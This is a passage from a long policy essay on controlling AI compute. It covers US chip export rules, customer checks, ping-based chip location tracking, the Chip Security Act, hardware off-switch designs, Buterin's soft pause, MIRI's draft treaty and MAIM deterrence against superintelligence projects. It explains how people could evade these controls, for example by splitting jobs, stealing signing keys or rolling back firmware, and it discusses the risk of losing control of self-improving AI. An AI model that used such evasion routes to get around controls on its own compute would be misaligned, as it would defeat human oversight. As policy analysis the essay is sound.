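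A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also uses the rule to put pressure on governments, by threatening import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

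The Commerce Department did not write any of this itself. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council did. (An executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

### Knowing the customer

Data centre operators can obey the remote-access rule only if they know who their customers are and who owns them. BIS therefore requires data centre operators, chip exporters and foreign chip manufacturers to investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. In effect, this is a know-your-customer rule for overseas cloud providers.

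The US had already tried a more direct version in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

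The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the reports on training. The identity checks kept their legal basis, an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

Banks routinely check customers' identity, so cloud providers could have done the same, although shell companies can hide an owner. Checking use would have been harder, because cloud customers expect their work to stay confidential and a provider may see little more than how busy the machines are. Recommender systems are exempt, so a provider that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer has to find out how the retailer uses them. The provider needs no licence if the retailer uses the chips for product recommendations, but does need one if it trains a language model.

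Some supporters value customer checks mainly for the information they provide. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even if nobody wants to block the customers, the US government needs the checks to know how China uses rented compute and gets around existing controls.

The obvious way around these controls is still to split a job among providers. The rule counts linked sites together, but a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. This would work well for running finished models, because each copy can run on its own, but badly for a large training run, in which chips must exchange data constantly. So the limit of 760 H100s is probably more effective against training than against use, although BIS set it low enough to cover both.

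### Checking where a chip is

Customer checks can't stop somebody from shipping servers to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote an October 2026 report on chip tracking with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

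Feldgoise explains that factories outside the US make most of the chips, which may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The chips can be diverted at each sale. BIS looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to sites abroad, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the agency's resources are extremely constrained. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices track the crate, so they don't help once the chips have been unpacked.

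Ping-based location verification uses the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The reply time therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

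The signal has to travel there and back, so if a chip in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its answer.

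A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. This makes the method harder to fool than GPS, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the think tank IAPS. The method is much less precise than GPS but good enough to tell Malaysia from China. IAPS also found that developers could probably build the system in software alone, at fairly low cost.

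A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one is inconclusive, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or the network could be busy. A chip that doesn't answer at all may be on the black market, broken or in storage. The secret key is another weak point, since a smuggler who managed to copy it could have a machine in Singapore answer for a chip in China.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared pings with other ways of locating a chip, including GPS, inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections and visits by inspectors. They found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

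Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as expecting tracking to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling it would deter "unknowable" and warns that pings have serious limitations. He recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious result. He doesn't expect any enforcement system to stop smuggling completely, and thinks a realistic goal is to find and break up the large rings.

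A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American cloud company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but it is weaker against a combination of controls, because customer checks can cover rented chips while location pings cover smuggled ones.

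### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Congress has considered making location checks compulsory since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip. Companies would report any failure to confirm whether this had happened, along with signs of tampering.

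Under the committee's text, Commerce could choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so pings are not required. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman would prefer surprise inspections like those nuclear inspectors carry out.

Rehman also objects to the schedule. The bill now allows a year for the basic mechanism, up from 180 days in its first version. Stronger mechanisms could take four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty.

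The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the whole idea in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

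Foster co-sponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account. But his account fits with the findings of IAPS and CSET, and with Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The claim that tracking is infeasible therefore looks weak, although the industry could still reasonably object to its cost or its effect on foreign buyers. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which comes close to an off-switch.

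Supporters of the act think it could increase exports. BIS currently has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that tracking would let BIS approve more sales without losing chips to smugglers. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the main worry is diversion, but the argument doesn't apply to sales to China itself.

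The act's chances improved in late 2026, after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang resigned in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

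Five days later, before the House had voted on it, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies to track their chips, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, for 18 months. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access, so a future administration could not simply drop the November rule as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

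### What the controls have achieved

China has far less compute than the US. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. The site's chips draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 in a standard server. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be only 13% of Colossus 2's November 2026 capacity.

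Export controls are not the only possible reason for this, because American companies also have more money to spend on data centres. A comparison of two sites is also weak evidence about two countries. Chinese demand for foreign chips is better evidence that the controls make a difference. In *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Smuggling is further evidence, since buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for chips that a local factory could replace.

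Smuggling is also the best evidence that chips get past the controls. If each of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips matched an H100, they would equal more than five Horingers and add almost half to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially own. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers can only model the smuggling beyond the more than ten schemes that indictments and journalists have exposed, which set a minimum. If half of all smuggling is hidden, a possibility raised in Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, the true total is twice what investigators have detected. If 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

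Still, a control that some chips get past can keep most of the compute out. The 450,000 chips over two years are far fewer than the three million in one year that the Council on Foreign Relations considers for open sales.

### How opponents answer

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that states will keep using export controls but rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It says that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and that developers adapt their algorithms to the chips they have. Smaller models, which don't need the most advanced chips, also become more valuable as companies adopt them for particular tasks. Chatham House expects people to get around any single control and recommends relying on several.

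The argument about algorithms is more serious, because better enforcement can't fix the problem. Colossus 2 has almost 14 times the capacity of Horinger. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collected, a developer at Horinger could match today's results from Colossus 2 in eight months to two and a half years. By then the Americans would have advanced further, so they could keep their lead. But if the worry is that a rival will reach some particular dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon, the controls only delay that, even if the American lead is permanent.

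Another objection is that denial pushes China to do without American chips. This was one argument for selling H200s, since Chinese companies that kept buying from Nvidia would have less reason to switch to Huawei. The evidence so far doesn't support it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to slow China's effort to build its own chips. If China will pursue independence whatever the US sells, then the US gives up compute for little more than the 25% fee. Opponents can fairly reply that years of controls had already convinced Beijing that it couldn't depend on American suppliers, and that the policy changed too late to alter that view.

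Foreign governments also object to the controls. Beijing denounced the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026), and after the November rule it warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The attitude of third countries may matter more, because the controls depend on their cooperation. CSIS questions whether chips with built-in tracking will preserve global trust in American technology. A data centre in Jakarta now needs a US licence for its chips, must investigate its customers' owners on Washington's behalf and may soon have to let an American agency check where its hardware is. It has few alternatives today, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. If that changes, third countries will be able to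 buy elsewhere.

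## The case for an off-switch that all sides agree to

US export controls limit China's supply of chips but leave American companies free to train whatever they can afford. Another group of researchers would put every country's chips under the same control. They want governments to work together to build the means to stop large-scale AI everywhere, and to finish before anyone needs it.

Supporters' best argument for starting early is that designers need years to add a new security feature to a chip, and data centres then need more years to replace their old chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect the most ambitious version of their proposal to take several years to develop. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger before ordering the work would then have to wait years for a switch. An unused switch should cost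 developers little, though like a sprinkler system, it could go off by mistake and cause damage.

That risk makes some supporters of compute governance hesitate. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote enforcement has significant downsides and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

### How offline licensing works

The simplest design is offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a signed, unexpired licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update.

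It relies on digital signatures. A regulator signs each licence with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The licence itself is a small file with the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second, that gives:

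10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or just under six days

The chip then goes through these steps:

1. When it starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
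4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it shows an error message and does no more computation until the owner supplies one.

The chip needs no internet connection for any of this. The owner of an isolated machine could email the regulator a list of chips and load the licences by hand. To shut the chips down, the regulator stops issuing licences, so there is no "off" signal for an owner to block by shielding them. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal that stops a train when the driver releases it.

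Other versions change what the licence measures or what happens when it runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes counting FLOP instead of clock cycles, with a national regulator or a treaty body setting each chip's quota. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, which switches on processor features for customers who pay.

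Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid refusing their own customers. But chipmakers still hold the key that signs firmware. Anyone who stole that key, or bribed the right employee, could bypass the regulator's switch by producing firmware that looks genuine but lacks the licence check.

Chip owners could also try to reinstall old firmware, copy one licence to many chips, tamper with the meter, or save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes common security features to counter most of the software attacks, and public documents suggest that the H100 has the essential ones. Physical attacks would still work, but they may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Owners could defeat the scheme most easily by not installing the update, so governments would have to order them to install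 it, or make installation a condition of a warranty or of future purchases.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips could carry it within a year. Petrie also thought it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its chips in 2021. Yet *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms of this kind as largely policy proposals. The main obstacle so far seems to be that no government has asked for such a mechanism.

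### Putting the switch inside the chip

A firmware check is a single point that a skilled attacker might bypass. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of security blocks built into the chip. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old or copied licence won't work. Each block also performs a small but essential task, such as routing data to the left or the right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

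Each block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A state would be harder to stop because it may have influence over the factory that makes the chips.

The keys are the weak point, because a thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Keeping more backups makes destruction less likely but theft easier. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign licences, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

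The length of a licence involves a similar choice. Licences that last for days let data centres keep running through a network failure, but a regulator who wants to stop a training run has to wait for them to expire. At 40% utilisation, a site with the capacity of Colossus 2 performs about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, which is more than twice the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Weekly licences would stop a long project, but a short one could easily finish before its licence expired.

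### Flexible guarantees and slower connections

An off-switch can stop a chip but can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose hardware that can, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. The processor can sign statements about the AI chip's work, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys and, in some versions, destroys the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

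The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It could block large training runs that lack a licence, or stop a run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Signatories would change the rules through firmware updates, and a device that missed an update would stop working. The suggested interval between updates is three months, which is far too slow for an emergency, but the signatories could shorten it.

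FlexHEGs would have to resist tampering by governments, and Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may fall short. They also admit that the hardware can't detect a user's purpose, such as whether someone searching for security flaws plans to repair or exploit them. Development could start with existing parts. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider retrofits as well as new chips, including a version that turns a server's network controller into the guarantee processor. Locks, seals and cameras could protect the first machines.

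A cruder method limits the connections between chips. Ansari discusses a proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, to keep communication below 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips, or pod. Chips in the same pod could still exchange data at full speed. Large training runs need constant communication among thousands of chips, so the limit would make a chip nearly useless for such runs, though it could still run models well enough to be useful.

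Software that trains models with less communication between chips could defeat this limit, and researchers are looking for ways to do that. An owner might also link many small pods and accept a slower run. But the limit needs no licences, so nobody can abuse it to shut down a hospital's computers.

| Design | Who can withhold permission | What happens then | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | A regulator, or several signing jointly | The chip stops or slows when its licence runs out | Proposal for existing chips |
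| Embedded off-switch | Any authority that the chip's designers build in | Security blocks stop essential operations | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Anyone from the owner alone to a group of states | The device stops after a missed update | Several years of research, though some parts exist |
| Networking limit | Nobody, once the limit is built in | The chip keeps working in a small group | No such chips, but slow cables are available now |

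### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the best-known version of a shared off-switch in January 2025. He generally wants to speed up technology, especially technology for defence, and would try legal liability for AI harms first. But in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says that if he became convinced liability was too weak, he would support giving the world the ability to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

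Each new industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that needed a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. If any of them didn't sign, the chips would stop working. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is one reason a shutdown would cut compute by less than 100%.

The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies couldn't shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Petrie's firmware licences, by contrast, are each valid for a single chip. That is useful for disabling smuggled chips, but it also lets whoever issues the licences favour some chip owners over others.

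Buterin's main worry here is that governments will exempt their own armed forces from any safety law they pass. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. A signature that works on every chip can't exempt them, unlike a law that orders data centres to shut down. He also objects to export controls because they involve trusting one side and not the other, and to a proposal that the US race ahead and then force China to accept limits.

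This fairness also means that nobody can use the switch for anything small. If one company lost control of a model, the three bodies could stop it only by stopping nearly every other company too, including those doing medical research or trying to repair the damage. The three bodies might hesitate until it was too late. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* calls a complete shutdown too drastic for a similar reason, and favours chips that run at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

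Requiring all three signatures also makes accidents likely. Suppose each body independently misses one week in a thousand because of a cyberattack, a strike or a quarrel over its budget. The chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in five years, or 260 weeks, is:

1 − 0.999^(3 × 260) ≈ 54%

If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall below 0.1%. But two bodies could then keep the chips running against the third's wishes, and a thief would need only two keys. Buterin's rule makes it much easier to stop the chips than to keep them running, which suits people who fear AI more than they fear an outage. Petrie's earlier paper mentions a two-thirds rule as one possibility.

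Old chips are another problem, because Buterin's component would go only into new ones. If the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 stayed in use without it, the world's stock would have to grow tenfold before a shutdown could disable 90% of it. At one doubling a year, that would take more than three years.

Buterin calls the hardware pause a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so the pause would only give people time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. One critic called it naive to expect such a pause without military enforcement. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

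### The terms of the MIRI draft

Buterin's chips would run freely until an emergency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, would impose limits now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such a system, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The US and China would lead the agreement.

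The draft sorts training runs by compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country can refuse. The developer has to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.
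- For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ceiling is 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, but governments can restrict the compute that would improve them.

These limits are very low. The cap is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Colossus 2 could reach the cap in under 40 minutes. Even a university with 1,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in about seven hours, and would then need two governments' permission to continue.

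Scher and colleagues chose the numbers cautiously because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. The estimate they use is that these cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. This is much more intrusive than a limit on hardware, and the draft's commentary calls restricting research "normally a bad idea".

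Governments would also have to bring most AI chips into monitored sites. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would count as a covered cluster. Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and gather them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

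The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The owner of a slightly smaller cluster could therefore break the rules, but only slowly. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

At the declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips so that the site could run models but not train large ones. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

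This off-switch needs no new technology. An operator can disconnect a data centre from its main and backup power, and outsiders can check its power draw, and perhaps its heat, without going inside (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). An operator can also unplug individual servers in view of a camera. Shutting down a whole site also stops everything else in the building, so the draft calls for countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote controls to take another two to five years, and would rely on inspectors and physical disconnection until then.

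The draft's main weakness is that it leaves existing models running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Scher and colleagues say that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also need more invasive measures to control the running of models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research suggests that the draft's assumption about existing models no longer holds. A treaty would now need stricter terms than the draft contains, which would make it harder to agree on.

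### Rival caps

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would set the training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, with a separate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running a model. Colossus 2 would need about 26 days to reach that cap. Aguirre's cap would have permitted xAI's Grok-3, which MIRI's would have ruled out along with many much smaller models.

A higher cap is easier for companies and governments to accept, because it takes away less of what they already have. But it gives a margin of safety only if today's largest models are far from dangerous. Better algorithms would also let smaller runs produce equally capable models. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run at MIRI's lower cap in a little over six years would match a run at Aguirre's cap today.

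In 2023, Andrea Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a different exception, in which a single multinational project would develop advanced AI and everyone else would be banned from doing so. This would keep some of the benefits of advanced AI and end the race between companies. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human values. The choice between a joint project and a full halt therefore depends mostly on how hard that problem is, which experts disagree widely about.

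### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

The first big public dispute about off-switches was over an alleged one in Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia says doesn't exist. In mid-2025 a member of Congress proposed that AI chips include location checks and restrictions on starting up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

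Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, answered both governments in a blog post on 5 August. He denied that the chips had back doors or kill switches and urged policymakers not to require any (Brodkin, 2025, *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*). The company had to reassure both regulators and the public, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). An American mandate to include them would have undercut Reber's denial for every future Chinese customer.

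Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a serious security argument against built-in switches. It says a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Governments and companies worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in computer processors, and Nvidia argues that it would be strange to add a vulnerability on purpose.

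Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have held spare keys to users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the existence of a back door damaged users' trust. Nvidia compares a kill switch in a GPU to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Petrie's designs avoid some of these problems. The Clipper chip gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas an offline licence only allows or stops computation. Petrie's main embedded design also stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who takes one apart learns nothing that would unlock or disable the others. Nvidia mostly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, and these designs would be public. Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, and a sensible rule could also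 exempt the chips in scanners and radar.

But the authorisation keys are still a single target, much like the Clipper chip's spare keys. Splitting them among several parties makes theft harder but doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker who only wants to cause damage may just need to keep one required party from signing. Nvidia's parking-brake comparison is also partly right, since the chip's owner can't refuse. A fairer comparison might be fitting every large vehicle with the breath-test lock that courts order for drunk drivers, whether or not the driver drinks.

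China's questions show why it is hard to persuade foreign buyers to accept a switch that only one country controls. A Chinese buyer has to assume that the US government would use an American switch in a crisis. The same buyer might accept a switch that also needed a Chinese signature, but only after checking that the chip contained no second, hidden switch. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design, monitoring the factories and letting experts from each side take sample chips apart, but no country has agreed to anything like this.

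Washington has meanwhile put tracking first. The options in the Chip Security Act, such as audits and location signals, would show where a chip is but would not turn it off. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes how the scandal surrounding Nvidia's Jensen Huang has stirred debate about whether the US does enough to keep its chips out of China. That debate may lead to stronger controls on chips, but they would be American controls aimed at China, which supporters of a shared switch want to avoid.

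### Who holds the keys

The most serious political objection is that whoever holds the keys could misuse them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". A government could deny licences to a newspaper, an opposition party's data centre or a company that refused to cooperate.

The usual remedy is to require signatures from several states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens this to distributing a veto. If the US and China both had to approve a rule, neither could easily write one that served only itself. This protects governments from each other, but gives people less protection when their governments agree. For example, the two governments might both want to limit encrypted or uncensored AI services, and could pass a rule to do so. Smaller countries would also have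 little say under the MIRI draft, whose governing council starts with only the US and China as members.

Buterin's all-or-nothing signature gives better protection against this kind of abuse, because nobody can use it to punish a newspaper without shutting down the government's own data centres. It still allows blackmail, because a body that can stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature could demand money or political concessions each week. FlexHEGs that only verify claims would avoid both dangers, and would leave any response to a violation to ordinary politics.

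Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. Someone who expects slower progress would see the treaty as creating a new power over everybody's computers to protect against a distant threat.

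A state that can make its own chips could also leave the system by making them without the switch. That limits abuse, since the other signatories can't keep such a state in the system forever, but it also means the switch can prevent less. Petrie and colleagues modelled when a state would prefer to stay. They found that an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if victory was no more than about 1.5 times as valuable as the existing balance of power.

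A simplified calculation shows how these figures fit together. Let the balance of power be worth 1 to a state, and let both defeat and catastrophe be worth 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then:

0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

At those limits, breaking the agreement is worth almost exactly as much as keeping it. If a government thought victory was worth twice the balance of power, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.35 times the balance of power, and the government would have a reason to leave. Quick detection would lower the 75% chance of winning, because rivals could respond before the violator got far ahead. At a 50% chance, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.9 times the balance of power to the same government, so it should stay.

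## The case for deterring rivals by threat of sabotage

A shared off-switch needs an agreement that no government has signed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a strategy for rivals who may never sign one. Each great power would watch the others' most advanced AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed MAIM in March 2025. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back.

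### Why the authors think the standoff already exists

A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals couldn't rely on promises of restraint, because nobody could enforce them afterwards. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Other governments would therefore see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeded or failed.

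Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. Chinese developers may be only months behind American ones, but that gap could become enormous if the leader's research suddenly ran many times faster.

Frontier AI projects are also easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

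"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default. Spies watch foreign AI companies and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' infrastructure as part of their normal work, without any formal agreement between states. The paper also recommends that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to each other as the technology changes. Even if states already behave this way, the recommendation could be wrong, because that behavior may make the world more dangerous.

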